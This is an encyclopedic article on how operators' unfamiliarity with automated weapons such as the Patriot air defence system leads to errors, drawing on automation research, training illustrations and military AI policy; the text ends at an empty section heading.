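# Operator Unfamiliarity with Autonomous Military Systems as a Source of Error

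## What operators of automated weapons do and what they need to know

In an automated weapon, a computer does part of the work of finding, identifying and attacking a target. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly against aircraft and missiles that arrive too fast for a purely human response. The person who controls or supervises the weapon while it is in use is usually called the operator. Much of the operator's job is to notice when the weapon is about to do something wrong and stop it, which is difficult without knowing what it does when it is working normally. Unfamiliarity can therefore cause errors even when the equipment works, the crew is rested and the orders are sound. The same is true of ships with computerised steering and drones that fly part of their route alone.

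### One engagement, two modes

Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system since the 1980s, is a good example of what operators of automated weapons do. A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station, which is the only part crewed during an air battle. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an Army field manual for the crews, divides the job between two operators at separate consoles. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. The software has changed a great deal since 1987, but the order of events in the manual still gives a fair picture of the work.

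Once the software has a steady radar track of an aircraft, it tries to identify the aircraft, first by IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio challenge. A valid reply to the most secure form of the challenge marks the aircraft as a true friend. If there is no such reply, the software keeps a score. The aircraft gains points for flying along an agreed safe corridor and can lose them for entering a prohibited area or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the software uses the total to update the aircraft's label, which ranges from friend through unknown to hostile. The crew or its battalion headquarters enters the corridors and areas beforehand and picks one of three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert or war.

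The software then checks whether the rules in force allow it to fire. Under "weapons hold" it engages nothing automatically, under "weapons tight" it engages only hostile tracks, and under "weapons free" it also engages unknown ones. It calculates how many seconds remain to launch a missile in time to protect whatever the aircraft is approaching, and places the target in a queue that it re-sorts every second.

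Up to this point the operator may not have touched anything. In semi-automatic mode, the operator now reads the queue and must press a switch to engage each target. In automatic mode, the system works down the queue by itself. The operator sees a countdown to launch, which includes a review period that the crew can set, and can intervene before it ends. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the operator can still abort a missile in flight in either mode, but that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a person can influence an engagement already under way.

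The 1987 manual is also full of small behaviours that an operator could not guess from the screen:

- With automatic identification on, pressing the "unknown" switch does not keep an aircraft unknown. It wipes the old label and lets the software assign a new one, which may be "hostile".
- Shutting off the radar's transmissions destroys any of the battery's missiles already in flight.
- The queue on the screen stays in its old order until the operator calls it up again. A blinking target number is the only hint that the real order has changed.
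- In automatic mode the system does not wait when it predicts that terrain will hide the target before the missile arrives. The U.S. Army advised operators to use their own judgement and delay such shots.

None of this is hard to learn, but an operator who has missed one point can press a switch that seems right and get a result quite different from what they expected from its label.

### Terms for the machine and for the person watching it

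Operators rely on a mental model, a working idea of what the system does, when and why, in place of the manual. An operator who knows that Patriot's "unknown" switch means "score it again" has a better model of the system than one who takes the label literally. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, treats a good model, built before the weapon goes into use, as a basic requirement. Puscas explains that it should cover how much the machine does alone, how to tell whether it is behaving properly and, for software that learns, how it is likely to change.

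Automation means that a device takes over some of a person's observing, information processing, deciding or effort, as when Patriot's software labels an aircraft. Definitions of autonomy differ. Hawley reserves the word for systems that run entirely without human guidance and leave nobody able to intervene, which excludes Patriot even in automatic mode. The Pentagon's 2023 directive uses a broader definition. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that it covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, even if an operator is supervising it. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit that definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon's categories rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology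 is. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

Puscas instead distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by their predictability. Automated systems generally follow fixed rules, while autonomous ones are harder to predict. She adds that operators often cannot see the difference, which matters more to the question of what they know than how a system is labeled.

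Under supervisory control, the machine runs the task while the operator sets goals, watches and intervenes when needed. A Patriot operator is a supervisor in automatic mode but much closer to a traditional gunner in semi-automatic mode. This difference can lead to mode errors, in which the operator takes an action that would be right in a different mode. For example, an operator might do nothing out of caution, which holds fire in semi-automatic mode but lets the system fire in automatic mode.

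Supervision matters more because automated weapons handle some situations worse than others. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail in unusual or ambiguous situations outside its design, and Patriot's automatic mode was brittle from the start. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its firing logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost any object at that altitude was a target. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace where a track may be a missile, an enemy jet or an allied aircraft returning to base.

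Operators can trust an automated weapon too much or too little. Automation bias is following the system's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no alert. For example, an operator might accept a "hostile" label without checking the aircraft's height, speed or route. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice that is right. An operator who distrusts the software might insist on approving every shot during a mass missile attack and fall behind as missiles land. Calibrated reliance is relying on the system only as far as its actual reliability in the situation warrants. A crew might sensibly let Patriot engage a salvo of ballistic missiles automatically, but closely check its classification of a single fast track near a friendly air corridor. This requires knowing where the system is reliable and where it is not, rather than having a general attitude of trust or suspicion.

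### Errors that come from not knowing the system

An unfamiliarity error is one an operator makes because their mental model of the system is missing, wrong or out of date. These errors take three forms, and Patriot's history has examples of each.

Operators are sometimes never taught how their system behaves. A series of operational tests showed that Patriot's software could mistake one kind of air target for another. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it), this information did not reach operator training, tactics or standing procedures. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so they could hardly have guarded against that error.

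Operators sometimes learn a system's behaviour as a drill, which fails in unusual cases. Army investigators criticised Patriot training for drilling crews in routines at the expense of judgement. A crew that runs its routine perfectly has good reason to think it is ready, and so do the officers who grade it. Hawley observes that people trained this way are brittle in the same sense as the software. This is a problem because operators are there to handle the cases that the software cannot.

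Operators' knowledge sometimes goes out of date because the software changes. Hawley reports that when the Army tested a major new Patriot software build in the mid-2000s, its evaluators concluded that the build demanded more of operators than the existing training standard provided. Skill also fades, because a supervisor whose machine works well gets little practice at taking over. Software that keeps learning in the field would make the problem worse, because the system in use may not quite match the one the operator trained on. In a 2024 concept note, the UK government warns that even access to an AI system's source code may not be enough to predict its outputs.

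Errors can also have causes other than unfamiliarity. A rough test is to ask whether the error would still have happened if the operator had fully understood the system and everything else had been the same. If the radar shows a missile that does not exist, the cause is an equipment fault, and knowledge will not remove the false track, though it may make the operator slower to shoot at it. Full knowledge does not prevent lapses of attention either. The general who asked for a study of Patriot crews after 2003 described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who knows the system well can still err because of time pressure, as when a crew has under ten seconds and needs thirty; bad orders, such as a command to use automatic mode in a sky full of friendly aircraft; or a badly designed display.

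Real accidents usually mix these kinds of error, and the record does not always make it possible to separate them. In one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, an officer ordered launchers to ready status while the batteries were in automatic mode, which amounted to an order to fire. Hawley leaves open whether the officer did not know this or forgot it in the heat of the moment. Not knowing would be an unfamiliarity error and forgetting would be a lapse, but an observer would see the same order in either case.

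The label "operator unfamiliarity" also needs care because it can be accurate and still be convenient for a designer or commander. Hawley reviewed two decades of Patriot assessments and found that the most common way to play down a human-performance problem was to treat it as an isolated training issue to be fixed later, which usually didn't happen. Hawley traces the crews' shortcomings to choices that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

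### How operators learn a system

Operators build their mental models in five main settings, and each leaves gaps.

In the classroom, operators can learn the rules behind the machine's behaviour, such as how its scoring works and what each mode permits, and the faults testers have found. False beliefs are easiest to correct there. But classroom teaching gives no practice under pressure, and operators learn about the faults only if somebody tells them. One expert told Puscas that engineers readily show where a system works best but find it harder to be open about its weaknesses.

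Simulators let crews repeatedly practice situations such as a mass attack or nearly shooting down an ally. But they can only present scenarios that someone thought to write, and Hawley regards extreme situations, which call for skilled intervention, as the hardest to train for. A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed Patriot in 2004 wanted training to include confusing scenarios with surprises that crews had not been briefed on. AI that keeps learning poses a further difficulty, according to Puscas, because it may learn one thing in the training environment and another in the field.

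Unit drills teach a crew to work quickly and together, and they are the right method for tasks such as setting up a radar, but they show the system behaving as everyone expects. Live exercises involve real equipment, radio trouble and aircraft, so they can expose behaviour that no simulator includes. They are also expensive and need close planning for safety. During the test of the new Patriot build, Hawley saw planners rewrite events to work around weaknesses in the crews' performance, so the crews missed the situations they most needed to see.

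Combat shows operators how the weapon behaves against a real enemy, but it is a poor way to learn because engagements are rare, feedback is unclear, and crews can draw the wrong lesson from success. According to Hawley, after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its crews worked in a culture of firing early and trusting the system without question. Operators who do learn something useful often take that knowledge with them when they leave, because the Army reassigns people from the control station before they become truly proficient.

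### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of evidence separates operator unfamiliarity from the other causes of error with a weapon. Hawley judges that specialists in human error are very good at predicting which kinds of error will occur, but very poor at predicting when and how many. If the crew in a trial is badly prepared, a poor result may reflect the system, the crew's training or both, and no later analysis can tell which.

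| Kind of evidence | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of supervision | Reasons to expect certain errors | Little guidance on how often they occur |
| Official rules | What armed forces require operators to learn | A requirement is no proof that anyone met it |
| Accident inquiries | Close detail on what a crew saw and did | Few cases, hindsight, and findings that often stay secret |
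| Mishap statistics | Many cases | Broad cause labels that lump unfamiliarity with other human error |
| Survey experiments | Random assignment, so a firmer grip on cause and effect | Answers about an imagined case, with no weapon and no clock |
| Training trials | Measured performance | Small groups and scripted scenarios |
| Observation of current wars | The newest weapons in real use | Secrecy, propaganda and no comparison group |

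## Why supervising automation is hard to learn

Most of the theory about supervising machines comes from industrial plants and airline cockpits. It also applies to weapons because supervisory control is much the same job in all three. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for air defence commanders and trainers, describes running an air battle from a control station as a form of process control, like running a chemical plant.

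### The tasks that designers leave behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the basic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over a process is hard for someone who has not been running it. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps. After a long spell of monitoring, the same people may overshoot and correct like beginners, and they cannot easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or their own skill has declined. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in up to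 half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this. Supervisors have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Keeping a log is a traditional way to hold operators' attention, but people can write down readings without taking them in. A deeper problem is that the supervisor cannot check the computer's decisions one by one, because the computer has the job precisely because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. A Patriot operator, for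 example, has no time to redo the scoring behind a "hostile" label. The operator might still notice that the supposed missile is flying like an airliner, but that requires some idea of what the software tends to get wrong.

Unfamiliarity explains only some of these difficulties. The half-hour limit on attention would also apply to the engineer who wrote the software. Some problems also develop too fast for training to help. Where a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Air defence crews sometimes still have to respond within seconds.

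### Surprised by the autopilot

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the mistakes airline pilots make when supervising the Flight Management System, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. The system has many modes and sometimes changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep the airspeed within safe limits. The aircraft may then do something that the crew did not ask for and cannot at first explain, which researchers call an automation surprise. In an earlier survey by Earl Wiener, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said that it had modes and features they did not understand.

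Sarter and Woods then put 20 volunteer pilots through a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had airline experience with the aircraft and six were finishing their conversion training. Most had no trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Just before take-off, each pilot had to explain how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason.

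The pilots only described this procedure, so the result does not measure how many would have run off the runway. Two of them suggested they would hold the levers back by hand. Even so, some of the pilots who got it wrong could explain how the throttle behaves during take-off but failed to apply this to an abandoned one. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and a written test would not have revealed the problem.

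The pilots were also poor judges of what they knew. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. They got by with a few familiar methods, and normal flying seldom exposed the gaps in their knowledge. This is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks operators whether they understand their system.

Some of these surprises involve mode errors. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper that counts military control systems among those affected, traces them to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding what it does, and predicting what comes next. A crash at Bangalore in 1990 seems to have involved all three. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the same input also switched the aircraft into a descent mode that ignored the programmed altitude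 limits and let the engines go to idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

A pilot who knew the rule might still have missed that the aircraft was inside the band, but one who did not know it had no reason to check. Better training addresses only part of the problem, because mode errors also depend on the machine's design. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that a mode error requires both an operator who has lost track of the setting and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different settings.

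### Coming back into the loop

Operators who know an automated system's modes perfectly may still be slow to take over from it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working things out themselves and were passively receiving answers. The effect depended heavily on how much control the operator kept.

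*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that pooled earlier studies and found the same trade-off more widely. As machines took on more of the task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because "the higher the trees, the harder they fall."

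Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are steps five and six on the ten-step scale of automation that Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Although the modes are only one step apart, an operator in semi-automatic mode must form some view of each target in order to approve each shot, while an operator in automatic mode has a veto and need not form one. If the lumberjack effect holds for missile crews, those who have been running in automatic mode should find it harder to step in.

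In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow looked for the causes of accidents in the whole system rather than just the operator. He argued that complex, tightly coupled systems, such as nuclear power stations, will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone does their job reasonably well. In a complex system, small faults in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with little time to intervene. A missile battery that shares data and airspace with other units and fires within seconds seems to be another example. If so, training can only reduce the risk so far, because no course can rehearse a combination of faults that nobody has thought of. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some organisations run very hazardous systems for years with few accidents,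 and gave constant training much of the credit. The two sides disagree more about how much training can achieve than about whether it helps.

### Does automation need more training or less?

The argument for less training is that automation takes over manual skills that are slow to learn, so a beginner can become useful sooner. Claims that soldiers can learn to use AI-guided drones in a very short course rest on this argument, and cockpit research gives it some support. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews convert to the 737-300 and found that difficulties with basic operations had almost disappeared after the early training sessions.

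Hawley and colleagues take the opposite view. They write that automation frequently increases the need for training, "contrary to popular belief", and often calls for more able operators. An operator may have to learn both automatic and manual operation, but using the automatic mode removes the chance to practise the manual one. Automated systems also tend to be more complicated than the ones they replace. Crew members have less reason to talk to each other when the machine is working, so they may be out of practice at working together when they need to. The cockpit research also supports this view, because in their last training sessions many of the crews still did not fully understand how the parts of the system fitted together. Casner (2019) observes that cockpit automation helped to prevent many common kinds of crash but led to new kinds, and describes a concerted effort to educate pilots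 in response.

Both sides can be right, because they are counting the training for different tasks. Handling a weapon means setting it up, entering data, choosing a target and launching, while supervising it means knowing when to stop it. Hawley and colleagues use a distinction by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen between skilled movements, the application of known rules, and reasoning about situations that no rule covers. Automation takes over most of the movements and many of the rules, leaving the operator with the reasoning, which is the hardest part to teach. An army that measures training by the time to a first successful launch will find that automation shortens it, because that test covers only handling.

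By Hawley and colleagues' account, Patriot crews before 2003 learned facts about air defence in the classroom and which switches to press in the simulator. Their training gave much less attention to using the facts to decide what to do. Bainbridge had made a similar complaint about industry, where companies taught operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to use their own judgement. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend her argument to training, which can also worsen the problem it was meant to solve, as Patriot's drills may have done.

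The amount of training operators need therefore depends on how much supervision the weapon needs. If a drone flies at one chosen vehicle in an area with no civilians or friendly troops, and a miss would waste only the drone, handling it may be most of the operator's job. Handling is a smaller part of the job for the crew of a missile battery under a busy air corridor.

It is less clear whether a supervisor must also be able to do the job by hand. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators "riding on their skills", and that their successors would not have those skills. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. This makes good sense for steering a ship, but less for intercepting a ballistic missile, which nobody can do by hand. For that task, the supervisor needs practice in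 judging targets.

### An illustration: training without failures

Supervisors can learn to recognise only the failures they encounter or hear about. Suppose a weapon fails at random in 1% of scenarios. A trainee who runs 50 scenarios has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures (0.99^50). With 300 scenarios, the chance falls to about 5% (0.99^300).

Even 300 scenarios may not be enough, because weapons fail in more than one way. If the 1% failure rate is made up of five equally common kinds of failure, a trainee has only about a 2% chance of seeing all five in 300 scenarios. Training is even harder with a more reliable weapon. If the weapon failed a tenth as often, about 74% of trainees would finish the 300 scenarios without seeing any failures. The shorter course also cannot give trainees an accurate impression of a 1% failure rate, because in 50 scenarios they see either no failures or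 a rate of at least 2%, twice the true figure.

This helps to explain the reliability paradox, in which better automation leads to worse supervision. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire about over-reliance, reviews research in which people were more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems. In one of the experiments, participants detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually, so making a system less reliable doesn't solve the problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated command-and-control task in which more reliable automation did more harm when it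 failed.

A lack of exposure to failures is probably not the whole explanation. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research on automation bias and linked the bias to mental load and to tasks in which the machine's advice is hard to check. An operator who has seen many failures might still accept a wrong label because checking it takes too much effort. Checking less may even be reasonable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information according to how valuable it is and how hard it is to get. By that standard, checking a system that is nearly always right is rarely worth the effort.

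People also often think imperfect automation is less reliable than it is, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), possibly because they expect it to be perfect and react strongly to its mistakes. Trainees may trust a system too little or too much depending on whether they happen to see it fail in their first week.

Researchers have tried deliberately including failures in training as a remedy. Bainbridge recommended simulating rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. But she warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate on the job to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

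### An illustration: what a veto costs

Good supervision requires both stopping the machine when it is wrong and letting it proceed when it is right. Suppose that a weapon recommends 1,000 engagements, 20 of them wrong. An operator who stops half of the wrong ones and mistakenly vetoes 2% of the other 980 prevents 10 errors but loses about 20 valid engagements. About two out of three of this operator's vetoes are mistakes, even though the operator vetoes few of the valid engagements.

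Training can change both rates. The table compares this operator with two others, one who has learned to be more suspicious in general and one who has learned what the weapon's failures look like. The numbers are again invented. The last column gives the break-even point, which is how many times worse a wrong engagement must be than a lost valid one before the operator does more good than harm.

| Operator | Wrong engagements stopped (of 20) | Valid engagements lost (of 980) | Break-even point |
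|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 10 (50%) | about 20 (2%) | about 2 times |
| More suspicious | 16 (80%) | about 59 (6%) | about 3.7 times |
| Better at recognising failures | 16 (80%) | about 10 (1%) | about 0.6 times |

An evaluator who counts only the errors that operators catch can't tell the two kinds of training apart. But the suspicious operator catches six more errors and loses about 39 more engagements. This is an improvement on the first operator only if a wrong engagement is at least 6.5 times as bad as a lost one.

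How much harm an error does depends on the circumstances. When the target may be an airliner, and a second battery could still stop it if it proves to be a threat, firing wrongly is far worse than failing to fire. When a ballistic missile is heading for a barracks, failing to fire may be the worse error. An operator with the same error rates can therefore make the system safer in one situation and more dangerous in another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its most demanding standard of oversight, under which people must intervene when the system is wrong and trust it when it is working well.

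### Systems that learn or change

The rules Patriot used to score aircraft in the 1980s fit into a field manual that a diligent trainee could learn. Nobody can write such a manual for a large neural network, because it learns its behaviour from training data rather than from written rules. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that users of a weapon that relies on such a network may not know what mistakes it could make, or why, and so cannot set sensible limits on its use. Patriot's testers found that it could confuse one kind of target with another, but that knowledge did not reach the crews. With machine learning, there may be no such knowledge to pass on until the failure happens.

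Testers can at least tell operators what types of failure to expect. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe systems whose output changes sharply after a tiny change in the input, or differs when the same input is repeated. Other systems perform much worse near the edge of the conditions they were designed for. A warning at that edge would help, but Larwood and colleagues note that the edge can be hard to detect and that how to confirm its location is still an open research question. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives a medical example of failure beyond the edge, in which a usually reliable system is given an unfamiliar type of case and reports with high confidence that the risk of cancer is low, and a busy clinician does not question the result.

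Frequent updates cause trouble even in systems without machine learning. When Sarter and Woods surveyed 737-300 pilots, three slightly different versions of the flight software were in use, and the format for entering some data differed between them. They collected 54 reports of the computer rejecting input because the pilot had used the format for another version, often when short of time. Some of these incidents contributed to aircraft breaking their altitude limits.

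Machine learning makes this worse because developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, which Wood and Rebera say can be too fast for anyone to review one version fully before the next replaces it. They propose that operators should get to know a system as an animal handler knows an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. This reasonably describes what skilled operators do, but it takes time and requires a system that stays fairly constant.

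### Where errors should appear, and how many

If the theory is right, errors from unfamiliarity should be uncommon in routine work, where even new supervisors look competent. They should cluster in unusual situations, around mode changes and soon after software updates. Operators would be bad at predicting their own mistakes, and crews with very dependable equipment would be among the least prepared when it fails. A mistake by an experienced crew in a slow, ordinary engagement would point to another cause, such as fatigue or a faulty display.

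The theory does not give the size of any of these effects. Hawley and colleagues describe many of its conclusions as rules of thumb, and cite the psychologist Neville Moray's view that the question of when operators should intervene lacks a solid theoretical foundation. Nobody can calculate from Bainbridge's paper how many hours of training would halve a crew's errors, or from the lumberjack effect how many seconds a Patriot operator loses by working in automatic mode. The two illustrations also depend on figures the theory does not supply, namely how often the weapon fails, how many failures a trained operator stops and how many valid shots that operator gives up. Those figures have to come from measurements of weapon crews, but the cockpit studies behind much of the theory measured pilots in a simulator, who were not under fire.

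## What militaries require operators to learn

Armed forces accept, at least officially, that operators should understand their weapons. The main official texts on autonomous weapons and military AI all call for some kind of training, but they don't specify how much understanding is enough or how to check it.

### Four texts

The most detailed policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. More than 50 states have endorsed the U.S.-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), a set of guidelines. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. At the UN, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons,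 a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

| Text | Does it bind? | What operators should understand | Hours, test or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the Pentagon, as policy rather than statute | How the weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and where it fails, in realistic conditions that include enemy action | None |
| Political Declaration | No | Enough about the system's capabilities and limits to judge its use in context and reduce automation bias | None |
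| JSP 936 | Yes, inside the ministry | How the system behaves and what its limits are | A general standard of "suitably qualified and experienced" |
| UN talks | No agreed instrument | Whatever "appropriate training and instructions" covers, in the words of a 2023 expert report | None |

Even the binding texts do not cover every agency or system. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the American directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand and unarmed craft, such as a drone boat steered by computer.

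The British standard comes from *Principles into Practice*, a teaching resource on military ethics that summarises JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls its principal policy framework for adopting AI. The standard describes a kind of person, and somebody must then decide who qualifies for each system. This is probably unavoidable, because a framework that broad could hardly set the training hours for one missile system.

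The UN talks have produced the least. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a critical account of the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A clear majority of states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal force. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Any one state can block a consensus, so this process is unlikely to produce a binding rule on operator training soon.

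### Who checks the training

Directive 3000.09 requires each military service to certify that its operators "have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine" and procedures, so that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The service must also review the training periodically. For some weapons, three senior officials must then verify, before the weapon goes into use, that "adequate" training is available and that operators and commanders use it.

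Many weapons do not need those officials' review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator selects the targets. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, as long as their targets are equipment, such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery that guards an air base in automatic mode appears to fit this exemption, as does much of a warship's air defence. The kind of weapon whose supervision worried Hawley most can therefore skip the senior check on training, and the service that bought the weapon and trained the crew certifies its own work. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the service's duty to certify operators.

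The directive makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for a weapon's autonomy and for developing certification and courses for the staff who test these weapons. It has no equivalent threshold for operators, so a service could meet the certification rule by recording that every operator finished the course, regardless of what they learned.

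One clause comes closer to measuring results. Before a reviewed weapon goes into use, the senior officials must verify that its training has "been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. But this requirement applies to the training programme, so a good average in a trial with selected crews would seem to satisfy it. A commander would learn little from that average about an individual operator.

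The Pentagon may not be doing everything its rules require. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow a separate 2022 plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that congressional auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. Two months earlier, the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts.

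### The pending revision

The 2023 directive may soon be revised. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by early September and a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum also orders a curriculum to keep national security staff up to date on what AI can and cannot do. This general knowledge might make operators more alert to brittleness, but it would not teach them what Patriot's "unknown" switch does.

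Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. A Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" rule into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists the bill's additions to that rule: supervision by an operator, a way to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and adequate monitoring data. These are mostly features of the machine, so a weapon could have all of them even if its operator did not know when to use the override.

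The bill's proposed register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses might help operators more. If trainers have access to it, they could use it to warn crews about faults that other crews have encountered. When Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the bill would pass, and the House version was less specific.

### Can anyone define enough?

The Army insisted on "positive human control" of Patriot, but according to Hawley, nobody ever clearly defined the term. Without a definition, a crew member who watches a countdown without understanding it could count as being in control. The newer texts use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes also has no formal or agreed definition.

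The vagueness is at least partly deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats said that the right level of human judgment depends on the setting, the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. The same reasoning applies to training, because any single number of hours would be too few for a Patriot crew or more than the operator of a simple drone needs.

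This is a good argument against a universal number, but a much weaker one against making each weapon programme set its own number and show that it works. The directive already takes this approach to machines, requiring reliability thresholds without fixing one figure for every weapon.

The lack of a standard also makes it hard to tell bad training from bad design. The directive requires a weapon's controls to be "readily understandable to trained operators", so whoever decides how much training is enough also decides how confusing the controls may be.

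An examiner could test an operator's mental model directly by stopping a simulated engagement and asking what the weapon will do next, and why. Such a test is easy to design badly. If the software is wrong in only one of 20 simulated engagements, a trainee who always agrees with it scores 95% without understanding it. The examiner needs to include many engagements in which the software is wrong and score them separately.

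The exam also has to be long enough. If the pass mark is 90%, a short exam could pass a trainee who can correctly predict the weapon's behaviour in 80% of such cases and fail one who can do so in 95%.

| Length of exam | Weaker trainee passes | Stronger trainee passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | about 38% of the time | about 91% of the time |
| 50 cases | about 5% of the time | about 96% of the time |

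With ten cases, the Army would certify more than a third of the weaker trainees. Fifty cases would take each operator perhaps a day in the simulator, which would cost little compared with a Patriot battery.

### How a Patriot crew gets its certificate

Detailed standards, which the directive lacks, exist at lower levels. The U.S. Army certifies Patriot crews through gunnery tables, a series of graded exercises that begins with basic crew tasks and ends with whole units working together. Passing Table VIII usually shows that a crew is ready for its wartime job. Evaluators time the crew as it sets up its equipment and watch it fight a simulated air battle from the control station.

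These operators are tested, but the tests may not measure whether they understand the software. An evaluator can time a crew and see that it engaged the hostile track and left the friendly one alone. That does not show whether the operator knew why the software had labelled the tracks that way or simply accepted labels that happened to be right. Army investigators had already faulted Patriot training for relying on drills, and a graded drill has the same limits as an ungraded one unless the scenario includes mistakes by the software.

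### After a software update

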